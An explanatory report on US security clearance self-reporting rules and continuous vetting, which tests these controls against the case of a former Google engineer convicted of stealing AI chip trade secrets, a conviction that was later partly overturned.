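An employee's report about herself normally goes first to her company's security officer, who passes it to DCSA. The government must then analyze whether the activity poses a potential threat to national security and take appropriate action, but SEAD 3 sets no deadline for the analysis. If the report raises a concern, the agency can investigate and decide whether the person should keep her eligibility. It can also share the report with counterintelligence officers, law enforcement or another agency where she works. Most reports of a marriage or a foreign vacation presumably lead to no further action.

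The first step may be the most valuable to an AI company because it informs the employer. When an engineer with Top Secret access reports a role at a foreign start-up, the company can ask whether the role conflicts with her job and review her access to model code well before DCSA reaches a decision.

Failing to report can lead to administrative action, up to the loss of eligibility. SEAD 3 itself sets no fine or prison term. Lying on a security questionnaire is more serious, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

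Since March 1, 2022, DCSA has checked contractors' compliance with SEAD 3 during its security reviews (DCSA, 2022). The reviewers look at the company's written procedures, including how it receives and handles reports, according to guidance from FISWG (2024), a Florida working group on industrial security.

### Whether self-reporting can catch a thief

The main objection to self-reporting is that it relies on the person with the most reason to hide something. An engineer who has agreed to take her employer's code to a foreign start-up is unlikely to name the start-up on a government form. Honest people will file a great many reports, but the one DCSA most needs might not be among them. If a third of the roughly one million cleared contractor employees took one foreign trip a year, DCSA would receive more than 300,000 itineraries.

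Hiding a reportable event gives the government a separate reason to remove a cleared engineer's access. Suppose travel records show that she visited Shanghai three times without telling anyone. To convict her of economic espionage, prosecutors would have to prove what she took and whom she intended or knew it would benefit, but the government could begin acting against her clearance on the basis of the trips and the missing reports. It might therefore remove her access long before it could prove a theft, or even if she had not yet stolen anything.

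This works only if SEAD 3 required a report. An engineer with Secret access who doesn't report a foreign job has not broken the foreign business rule, because that rule doesn't apply to her. The government would have to show that she failed to report a trip or relationship, or argue that the job itself was a security concern.

It also works only if some record exposes the event, and continuous vetting is meant to find such records. A flight abroad leaves a record with the airline and border officials. But a founder's stake in a private foreign company, or a weekly video call with its engineers, might not appear in anything a US agency routinely checks.

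Self-reporting probably works better with people who have not decided to do anything wrong. An engineer who receives a flattering invitation from a foreign institute has little reason to conceal it at first. If she reports it, a counterintelligence officer can warn her before she has accepted money or owes anyone a favor. A warning helps much less if she approached the institute herself.

The threat of losing a clearance is also weaker at an AI company than at a defense contractor. A missile engineer who loses her clearance may lose her career, while an AI researcher who spends one day a week on a classified project loses that day's work but can still open the company's commercial code unless her employer stops her. The NISPOM rule requires the employer to have a graduated scale of discipline for staff who break its requirements, but the company decides how far that discipline affects her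 commercial work.

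## How continuous vetting checks people who hold clearances

Continuous vetting runs automated checks on clearance holders and alerts security officials when the checks turn up something worrying. Someone who hides an arrest or a trip to Shanghai is therefore more likely to be found out. These checks are the centerpiece of Trusted Workforce 2.0, the government-wide reform of personnel vetting that began in 2018.

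### What the old system missed

Under the old system, investigators reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. In between, the government depended mostly on clearance holders and their employers to report problems. If an engineer with a Secret clearance was arrested a year after her investigation and nobody reported it, she could keep her access for nine more years.

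Reinvestigations could also be late. In April 2018 the government had a backlog of about 725,000 vetting cases, including those of people waiting for their first clearance, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). That backlog was one reason for the reform.

At first, the automated checks only supplemented reinvestigations. ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes them as a way to get more timely information between reinvestigations, some of which agencies could postpone if a person's record was clean. These checks are called continuous evaluation and are part of a broader system, continuous vetting, which adds information from a person's own agency and investigations triggered by a particular event or date.

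DCSA introduced the system in stages. By the fall of 2021, it had enrolled all of the Defense Department's cleared staff and contractors in version 1.25, which covered only criminal activity, terrorism and clearance eligibility, according to a news article quoted in the forum thread *DCSA provides "Continuous Vetting" update*. Version 1.5 added suspicious financial activity, foreign travel, credit and public records. People with clearances are now enrolled in version 1.5.

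### Which records the system checks

The seven categories come from ODNI's 2020 description. ODNI's later notice, *Continuous Evaluation Records* (2024), gives the general types of sources but names few individual databases.

| Category | Where the records come from | What a check might find |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance eligibility | Government clearance records | Another agency has suspended the person's access |
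| Terrorism | Government databases | A possible match with a known suspect |
| Criminal activity | Law enforcement databases | An arrest or an outstanding warrant |
| Suspicious financial activity | Government financial databases | An unexplained series of large cash deposits |
| Foreign travel | Government travel records | A trip the person did not report |
| Credit | Credit bureaus | A loan in default |
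| Public records | Commercial data companies | A lawsuit or a tax debt |

Clearance holders agree to these checks when they sign their security questionnaire. They can opt out, but their agency then can't revalidate their eligibility, so in practice they would be giving up the clearance.

It is unclear how often the system queries each source. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* says checks can pull data at any time while a person is eligible, and neither of ODNI's documents gives a schedule. "Continuous" may mean daily for one database and much less often for another.

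For some clearance holders, agencies learn of arrests in real time through an FBI service called Rap Back (short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back). The service keeps a person's fingerprints and compares them with new ones that reach the FBI, so it can notify her agency if the police arrest her and send in her prints. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it was extending Rap Back from a pilot group to contractors more widely. It is starting with people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, followed by those with prints on file since June 2010, and then everyone else, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Companies pay nothing to enroll the first two groups, and DCSA was still looking for ways to reduce or eliminate the cost of the third.

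Clearance holders must also still fill in a security questionnaire. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires contractor staff to submit a new one every five years, whatever their level of clearance, which is twice as often as before for people with Secret clearances. If an engineer at that level takes a foreign job that SEAD 3 does not require her to report, she should now have to disclose it within five years, though this still depends on her telling the truth.

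### Which records it leaves out

Continuous vetting does not check the employer's network logs. ODNI's notice lists government databases, credit bureaus, commercial data companies and vetting questionnaires as sources, but nothing from a private company's computers. If an engineer copies 3,000 files of model code to a personal account, the automated checks will not detect it. They also will not find her resignation letter, badge records or messages to an investor in Beijing.

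The definition of continuous vetting is broad enough to cover some of this. GAO's version includes "agency-specific data", and *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, a post on the blog of the jobs site ClearedJobs.Net, gives user activity monitoring as an example. A federal agency could use what it learns from monitoring its own networks when it vets its staff. But there seems to be no equivalent channel for data from a contractor's commercial network. The government would normally learn about the copied code only if the company noticed it and reported it.

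Routine checks probably still leave out social media. ODNI said in 2020 that the automated checks covered publicly available electronic information but not social media. In 2021 William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, said that the full Trusted Workforce 2.0 system would include it, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. That version has not arrived, and the 2024 notice refers to "providers of aggregated public source data" without mentioning social media. A separate directive allows investigators to look at public posts during a background investigation, and one who did so could discover that an engineer lists a Shanghai start-up on her public profile.

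The checks can still detect some side effects of a theft. A payment from abroad might lead a bank to file a report, and a trip to meet investors should appear in travel records. An arrest for stealing the code would also produce an alert, though law enforcement would already know about the theft by then.

### One arrest, from match to decision

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance is arrested for drunk driving. The police take her fingerprints and send them to the FBI. If she is enrolled in Rap Back, the FBI's system matches the new prints with the ones on file and notifies the government. Otherwise, a later check of criminal records has to find the arrest. The rules also require her to report the arrest herself, so DCSA may receive two reports of it.

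DCSA first decides whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. A fingerprint match is good evidence that the alert concerns the right person. A court record that matches only a name and date of birth is weaker evidence, and ODNI requires agencies to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm that the information is about the clearance holder. Nobody may take action against her based on an alert alone.

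If the arrest needs more work, investigators collect the facts. They might get the police report, check how the court case ended and interview her about her drinking. An adjudicator, the official who decides whether she can keep her eligibility, then weighs those facts under the national adjudicative guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The 13 guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
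- sexual behavior, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Each guideline describes conduct that raises a concern and circumstances that can reduce it. Drunk driving falls under both the alcohol and criminal conduct guidelines. After a single arrest, followed by treatment and a year without further incidents, the engineer might well keep her clearance. If she lied about the arrest to her security officer, the personal conduct guideline would also apply, and the lie could hurt her case more than the drinking. The adjudicator considers her whole record and, under the directive, must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

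DCSA can suspend a contractor employee's eligibility while a case is open, but taking it away permanently involves the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is independent of DCSA. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another ClearedJobs.Net post, a 2025 directive lists granting and suspending eligibility among DCSA's powers over contractor staff, but not denying or revoking it. The hearings office must make sure the employee gets due process before she loses her clearance. The government sends her a statement of reasons, and she can answer it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

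The office's lawyers check these statements for errors. Over the year to March 2026, they reviewed 1,024 and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes. They finished 95 percent of the reviews in under 45 days. DCSA's staff had presumably already examined every one of those cases, so the error rate is a good reason not to let an automated match decide anything.

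The engineer's employer can restrict her access sooner, but only if it learns of the alert. At a September 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained that DCSA sometimes contacts employees directly and brings in the company's security officer only later, ClearanceJobs reported. An engineer could therefore know about an open inquiry before her employer does.

### What the published figures show

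DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal year 2025, according to its fact sheet (DCSA, 2025). Contractors make up roughly a quarter of the people enrolled, but two reports of the September 2026 meeting give different counts. ClearanceJobs reported about 984,000, while *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported 948,000, so one of them probably swapped two digits.

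The most detailed figures on what happens to contractors are five years old. They come from a briefing in October 2021, DCSA (2021), when over 975,000 contractor employees were enrolled:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Valid alerts | 44,000 |
| Valid alerts with information not previously known | 19,000 (43%) |
| People involved | 16,000 |
| Average time gained, Secret | 7 years 1 month |
| Average time gained, Top Secret | 2 years 7 months |

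About one enrolled person in sixty had an alert, if the 16,000 people account for all 44,000 alerts. Most of the alerts involved crime or money. In the other 57 percent of cases, someone had already reported the problem, so self-reports and employers' reports were catching more than half of what the automated checks caught. That is more than one might expect from a system that relies on people to report their own problems, but the figure doesn't cover problems that left no trace in any database.

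"Time gained" is the gap between an alert and the date when the person's next reinvestigation would have begun. Inside Defense reported that in one 2021 case, DCSA validated an alert about an arrest warrant five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due. The averages probably overstate the benefit because they assume that nothing else would have brought the problem to light, when a colleague or a local newspaper sometimes would have. The average gain for Secret clearances is also longer than the five years we would expect if events were spread evenly over the ten-year cycle, so these alerts may be concentrated among people who had recently been cleared.

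Far fewer people lose their clearances. The 2021 briefing breaks down about 2,500 denials and revocations for contractor staff by source. Roughly 1,150 came from a category that combines continuous evaluation with incident reports and other requests, and most of the rest came from initial investigations. This breakdown doesn't show how many people lost a clearance because of an automated alert alone.

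The most common ground for those decisions was finances (1,823), followed by criminal conduct (1,309), personal conduct (1,211), drugs (624) and alcohol (608). One case can have several grounds. The guidelines closest to the theft of AI secrets, such as foreign influence, outside activities and handling of protected information, are not on the list. This fits the data sources, which are good at finding debts and arrests. An engineer who copies code but pays her bills and has no arrests is unlikely to stand out.

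Newer figures mostly measure the volume of alerts. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that officials had about 30,000 alerts a quarter to review in fiscal year 2023 and more than 100,000 a quarter by the spring of 2025. Some of that growth presumably came from adding people and types of record. Volume seems to have fallen since then. In the last three months of 2025, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, also on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, put the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people. At that rate, an AI company with 200 cleared employees would generate about nine alerts a year.

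Agencies do not all seem to count alerts in the same way. Jamison found that the Department of Homeland Security reported more than 500,000 in one quarter of 2026, with an average review time of 13 days. The department rated 92 percent of them low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. It may be counting every match before anyone screens it. The high-risk alerts still come to about 10,000 in three months, which is a lot for people to review.

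GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (December 2025) found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data that affect oversight. DCSA told contractors in September 2026 that it was developing better measures of how it handles alerts.

### Where the reform stands

DCSA stopped offering routine periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies had already nearly stopped scheduling them, going from 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 73 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which runs the reform, brings together senior officials from the White House budget office, ODNI, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Its report covers April to June 2026 and appears to be the latest available.

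The government depends on continuous vetting much more now that reinvestigations no longer back it up. The council rated progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five ratings, and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting. The shortfall is mostly outside the cleared workforce. The government had enrolled only 54 percent of people in "nonsensitive public trust" positions (jobs that could damage public trust but not national security) nine months after the deadline for enrolling all of them. It plans to offer continuous vetting to low-risk staff by September 2027 and to finish enrolling everyone by September 2028.

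For cleared staff, the problem is different: alerts create a lot of work. DCSA's pending cases that needed further investigation after an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An early alert is less useful if it then waits in a queue. Adjudicators also had a backlog of about 12,000 cases in March 2026, though these were mostly ordinary investigations.

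Cleared people are due to move from version 1.5 to the full version 2.0 in fiscal year 2028, but the move depends on a computer system that DCSA has not finished.

### The computer system that is years late

The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) system is supposed to handle every phase of personnel vetting, from the first questionnaire to continuous vetting. The Pentagon began developing it in 2016, after hackers stole vetting files and other sensitive records on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. It was supposed to be ready in 2019.

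It wasn't, and DCSA took over the project in October 2020. The agency then promised initial capabilities by the end of fiscal year 2023 and the retirement of all the old systems a year later, but it missed both dates. It paused development in early 2024 and has since switched from building a completely new system to modernizing the old ones and moving their data to the cloud.

By the end of fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal year 2031, for a total of about $4.6 billion. GAO found the new cost estimate reliable, unlike the previous one.

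The program now aims to finish development by the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 30, 2027) and shut down the old infrastructure the following year. GAO has less confidence in those dates. The program has not worked out its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay pushes back the finish, or analyzed the risks to the schedule as a whole. Program officials replied that a critical path would misrepresent how they work, in short cycles with frequent changes of plan. That could be a reasonable way to write software, but the program had promised in its April 2025 action plan to meet GAO's standards for a reliable schedule, and its record gives little reason to trust it without one. When the council updated its strategy in January 2026, it had pushed back at least 46 percent of the milestones related to NBIS since the previous April.

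The delays have held up improvements, but they have not stopped continuous vetting, because the old systems can run the checks. The council originally planned to finish the whole reform by the end of fiscal year 2026, but it is now due two years later, partly because of these delays.

### What agencies and contractors told GAO

GAO surveyed 45 federal agencies and a sample of 626 contractors for its 2025 report. At least 31 of the agencies said that enrolling their national security staff in continuous vetting, or in related services such as Rap Back, had reduced risk, saved money or brought some other benefit. They valued getting information quickly. But 42 of the 43 agencies to which the question applied found adapting their computer systems at least somewhat challenging, and a third of those surveyed said that NBIS delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

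Contractors were less impressed. GAO asked both groups whether the wider reform had changed their ability to manage risk when bringing in new people:

| Answer | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

The question was about new staff, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how well continuous vetting monitors existing staff. Fewer than half of the sampled contractors responded, and GAO did not test whether anyone's risk had changed. Still, the difference between agencies and contractors makes sense, because agencies receive the alerts and contractors often have trouble finding out about them. An estimated 35 percent of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert.

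Contractors were still complaining about this in September 2026. LaToya Coleman, now speaking as a security executive at the contractor ManTech, told the advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs, Jamison reported. DCSA has given companies no reliable timetable for resolving them. Coleman asked for expected processing times and earlier involvement of security officers. DCSA replied that it has trouble reaching some people with alerts, including some who have changed employers, and a company's security officer would often know where they had gone.

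## The Google engineer's theft, tested against each control

None of these controls applied to Linwei Ding while he copied Google's AI trade secrets. He worked on commercial systems, and nothing in the court record suggests that he had a clearance. But prosecutors and reporters have dated most of what he did, so it is possible to work out what each control would have shown, and how soon, if it had covered him.

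Five questions help to test the controls against a theft like his:

1. Was the person eligible for a clearance and covered by the rules?
2. What would he have had to report?
3. Which record check would have shown something?
4. What would monitoring have shown?
5. Would any of this have come before he finished copying?

The fifth question matters most to the company because prosecutors can use evidence found late to convict a thief, but the company can't make a secret safe again once he has his own copy.

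### What Ding did

Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the software that runs the company's supercomputing data centers, where it trains large AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential designs. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Those dates were allegations when prosecutors filed them, but a jury later convicted Ding on every count, and the theft convictions still stand.

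| Date | Event | Did Google know at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account | Logged, but not noticed |
| June 13, 2022 | He starts receiving emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up | No |
| October 29, 2022 | He travels to China and stays until March 25, 2023 | Unclear |
| December 2022 | He starts meeting investors to raise money for Rongshu | No |
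| April 17, 2023 | Rongshu's chief executive tells investors that Ding is its chief technology officer | No |
| May 2, 2023 | He makes the last of this series of uploads | Logged, but not noticed |
| May 30, 2023 | By now he is running his own start-up, Zhisuan, and applies to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator | No |
| November 24, 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing | Not until December 29 |
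| December 2, 2023 | While in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account | By December 8 |
| December 8, 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he has no plans to leave, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything | Yes |
| December 14, 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 | No |
| Mid to late December 2023 | He downloads the stolen files to his own computer | Apparently not |
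| December 26, 2023 | He resigns | Yes |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns of the pitch, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads | Yes |
| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home | Presumably |

Ding moved the files indirectly, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Estimates of how much he took grew as the case went on. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 a year later. The final figure was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of them as trade secrets. These documents described how Google designs its AI chips and links thousands of them into a supercomputer.

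The uploads seem to have come in two main batches. According to the prosecution's account in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Ding uploaded roughly 50 of the trade secret documents in 2022, around the time he joined Rongshu, and a second batch around the time he founded Zhisuan with Rongshu's chief executive in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury in closing arguments that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

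Ding first uploaded Google's files to his personal account 23 days before the first of the Rongshu emails that prosecutors cite. By the time Rongshu offered him 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock, he already had some of the files there. He had started looking for work in China in May 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), so the job search and the copying may have begun together. A security officer who watched only for approaches from foreign companies would have noticed Ding a few weeks too late to stop the first upload.

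### What Google noticed

Google already had much of the technical side of a good insider threat program. Its data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers. The company kept building entries, login addresses and authentication records in one database, which software and human analysts reviewed for signs of trouble. The system was supposed to alert the security team if someone's badge opened a door in California while their account logged in from somewhere else. Google also automatically limited network access for employees who traveled to China.

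Even so, the company first caught Ding more than 18 months after he started taking files, when it detected a new set of uploads. He told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He did not mention the 1,000 or more files he had taken earlier, or either of the Chinese companies. He kept his network access for another three weeks.

Ding was in China that day. A former intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on December 4, 6 and 8 to make it look as though he was at work. Google's location alert was meant to catch this kind of mismatch, but it is unclear whether the alert went off. Investigators discovered the trick around December 29, when they watched footage from the building's entrance.

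Ding's own publicity eventually exposed him. Five weeks after he pitched Zhisuan in Beijing, Google learned of the pitch, searched his network activity history and discovered the earlier uploads. The oldest record was 19 months old, and Google apparently found the uploads on the day it looked or very soon after.

The clearest missed opportunity was December 8. Google had caught an engineer sending confidential files to a personal account, and a search of his history would probably have turned up the rest. Instead, it relied on his signed statement that he had destroyed every copy. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The download therefore came after he signed the statement.

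A search on December 8 could not have undone the uploads. The files were in Ding's own account, which the FBI searched under a warrant on January 13. But an earlier call to the FBI might have let agents secure the account before he made another copy.

### The answers under the rules as they applied

**Eligibility and coverage.** Ding is a Chinese national, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so he could not have received an ordinary clearance. Without one, he would have been outside any insider threat program that the rules required Google to run.

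**Reporting.** SEAD 3 did not require Ding to report anything to the government. His employment agreement with Google barred any outside work directly related to the company's business, but he ignored this. The ban applied wherever the other employer was based, so Google's contract was stricter about second jobs than SEAD 3 is for someone with a Secret clearance. Google also told employees to report remote work from abroad.

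**Record checks.** Nobody ran record checks on him. US border officials presumably had records of his trips, but no one was comparing them with anything he had told an employer.

**Monitoring.** The NISPOM rule required no monitoring of the network he used. All the monitoring that did take place was Google's choice.

**Timing.** Google's first detection came on or shortly before December 8, 2023, seven months after the main series of uploads ended.

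### What a clearance would have changed

Suppose Ding had been a US citizen who held a clearance because he spent part of his time on a classified project. Suppose also that he otherwise did the same things, and that today's rules had applied throughout.

With a Secret clearance, he would have had to report both of his known trips to China. The longer trip matters more because it began, on October 29, 2022, while he was still copying files. Before leaving, he would have had to give Google's security officer an itinerary listing any planned contacts with foreign companies, including Rongshu if he already had meetings arranged. He might also have had to report his relationship with Rongshu's chief executive. But SEAD 3 would not have required him to report the job at Rongshu or the company he founded the next year.

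With a Top Secret clearance, he would have had to report his involvement with both Rongshu and Zhisuan. The exact date he joined Rongshu is unclear, but he received the offer in June 2022 and was raising money for the company by December, so that report would have been due sometime in those six months. The report on Zhisuan would have been due by early 2023, when, according to trial evidence, he was setting up the company. He would also have had to report a foreign bank account if he opened one for his salary.

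He is very unlikely to have filed honest reports, given that he had someone else scan his badge and signed a false statement when Google questioned him. A clearance might have made him more cautious, or perhaps deterred him from the theft, but nobody can test that. If he had gone ahead anyway, the controls would have had to catch him by finding what he left out of his reports.

Foreign travel is the only one of the seven types of record check that would clearly have shown something. Ding spent 147 days in China on the first trip, and border records should have shown his departure and return. The other checks look much less promising:

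- Authorities did not arrest him until March 2024, so criminal records would have been clean as far as anyone knows.
- A salary paid into a Chinese bank account would probably not have appeared in US financial databases.
- Commercial data companies that collect US public records would probably not have picked up a new company in Shanghai.
- Nothing in the court record points to trouble with debt or terrorism, or to a problem with a clearance at another agency.

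The travel check works only if Ding did not report the trip. He could have told Google that he was visiting family and left out the investors, and the border record would then have matched his report. A clearance holder who has read the rules would know that a partial report like this is safer than not reporting the trip.

If he had not reported his travel, the government might have noticed the gap by about December 2022, since contractors can submit employees' travel reports up to a month apart. DCSA would then have had to confirm the alert, open an inquiry and tell Google. The last date in the theft charges is April 17, 2023, roughly four months later. That is enough time in theory, but no rule requires DCSA to finish, or even to tell Google's security officer, within that period. Suspending his clearance would not have ended his access to chip designs unless Google also acted.

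Applying today's rules also makes the system look a little better than it was at the time. Contractors' duty to report foreign travel had been in force for only nine weeks when Ding left. The version of continuous vetting in use in the fall of 2021 did not yet check travel records, and it isn't clear that those checks would have covered him a year later.

Even if the engineer had held a clearance, the required monitoring would have detected nothing, because the files were on Google's commercial network. Reports from colleagues would probably not have helped much either. If the former intern had also been cleared, SEAD 3 would probably have required a report about the badge, but the known badge scans took place in December 2023, and the person who knew about them was helping the engineer.

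The insider threat program had the best chance of catching Ding. If he had held a clearance, the records the program had to combine could have included his upload logs. A security officer who received his itinerary in October 2022 might have noticed that five months in China was a long trip for an engineer with access to chip designs, and checked his network activity. She would have found five months of transfers to a personal account, and Google could have cut off his access before he boarded the plane.

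But no rule requires a program to search network logs after it receives a travel report. A program could just file the itinerary and still meet DCSA's minimum requirements.

| Possible warning | Earliest likely date | How far the copying had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Google's logs of the uploads | May 21, 2022 | Just started |
| Report of the Rongshu job (Top Secret only) | June to December 2022 | Between three weeks and seven months in |
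| Report of the long trip to China | October 2022 | Five months in |
| Alert about that trip, if he did not report it | About December 2022 | Six or seven months in |
| Report on Zhisuan (Top Secret only) | Early 2023 | Mostly done |
| Google's detection of new uploads | December 2 to 8, 2023 | Finished seven months earlier |

The answer to the fifth question therefore changes from no to possibly, for part of the theft. If Google had acted on the trip before the end of 2022, Ding would still have had the first batch of about 50 trade secret documents. Google might have prevented the theft of the other 55 or so, assuming that the two batches account for all 105. That would have required someone to decide to open the logs, which Google was free to do without a clearance system.

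If the engineer had held a clearance, what happened on December 8, 2023 could also have been different. Google would probably have had to report his uploads to DCSA as adverse information, and its insider threat official should have looked for other records about him. A signed promise would have been a poor substitute for that search. Still, Google would have gained only three weeks at the end of a theft that had lasted more than a year and a half.

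### The problem of hindsight

The warnings in the timeline are much easier to see in hindsight than they would have been for a Google security officer in October 2022. The company had the engineer's upload logs, logins and badge records, and perhaps knew where he was. It did not have the emails from Rongshu, his messages to Zhisuan employees or his presentations to investors, which now help make the uploads look sinister. Investigators probably found much of this evidence on the devices and accounts they searched in January 2024.

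Many innocent people also show the signs that were visible in Ding's case. According to his lawyers, more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took. Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty of them visits China in a year and one in fifty sends some work files to a personal account. About 3,200 people would show each sign, and about 64 would show both if the two habits are unrelated.

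This is a good argument for combining records, because an investigator can look into 64 people but not 3,200. Still, 63 of the 64 have probably done nothing worse than break a rule about file storage. Adding a resignation to the search would narrow the list further, but the clearest signs of theft often come late, and Ding resigned almost eight months after his main series of uploads ended.

Relying on prosecutions introduces another bias, because they include only thieves who got caught. Ding used a public conference to advertise a company based on his knowledge of Google's systems. The judge in his case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Someone who copied less, stayed at home and kept quiet would have left fewer traces for Google or the government to find, so a control that might have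 caught Ding won't necessarily catch a more careful thief.

### From conviction to acquittal

Authorities arrested Ding on March 6, 2024, on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese state.

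Ding asked the court to dismiss those charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the law has no such requirement, as Courthouse News reported. He pointed to a company memo about working with Chinese public universities and local governments, according to PYMNTS. But at a hearing in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

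At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, saying Google had published some of the technology in patents, labeled documents inconsistently and let a huge number of people open them. They also said that he never used, transferred or sold the files. After an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts on January 29. An FBI official called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

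On June 29 Chhabria denied Ding a full acquittal and a new trial but put off the question of whether Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

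Chhabria's reasoning depended heavily on dates. The theft charges covered uploads that ended in April 2023. The best evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December of that year, and included a presentation that cited national AI policies, an application to a government talent program in Shanghai and a memo about selling to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors argued that Ding could have had this plan from the start. Chhabria had told them at a hearing in June that it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

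In the August ruling, the judge found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding intended to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The December 2023 download might have solved the prosecutors' timing problem, because it happened after Ding had become interested in government customers. But Chhabria said at the June hearing that the prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer agreed and said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) also emphasizes timing, and how a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof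 of intent.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000, so one figure is probably a typo.

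Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal, but as of August they had not said whether they would, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

On October 19, the State Department separately sanctioned five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. It did not sanction Rongshu. Americans may no longer invest in or buy significant amounts of the five entities' equity or debt, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department used a law signed in January 2023 that covers foreign people and organizations that take part in or benefit from significant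 thefts of US trade secrets. As VOA describes it, the law does not require a link to a foreign government, so the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions.

### What the acquittal means for vetting

Judging by the trial evidence, an investigator who asked in April 2023 only whether Ding had ties to the Chinese government would probably have found none. She would have found a second job, a salary offer and a start-up in the making, all in the private sector. Ding applied to the Shanghai talent program at least seven months after the uploads that led to his conviction.

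The clearance rules are broader than that hypothetical inquiry, because they also treat private work for foreign companies as a possible concern. For Ding, a question about that work would have been the useful one. If the government extended only one reporting requirement to AI engineers, his case is a reason to choose outside work over contact with foreign officials.

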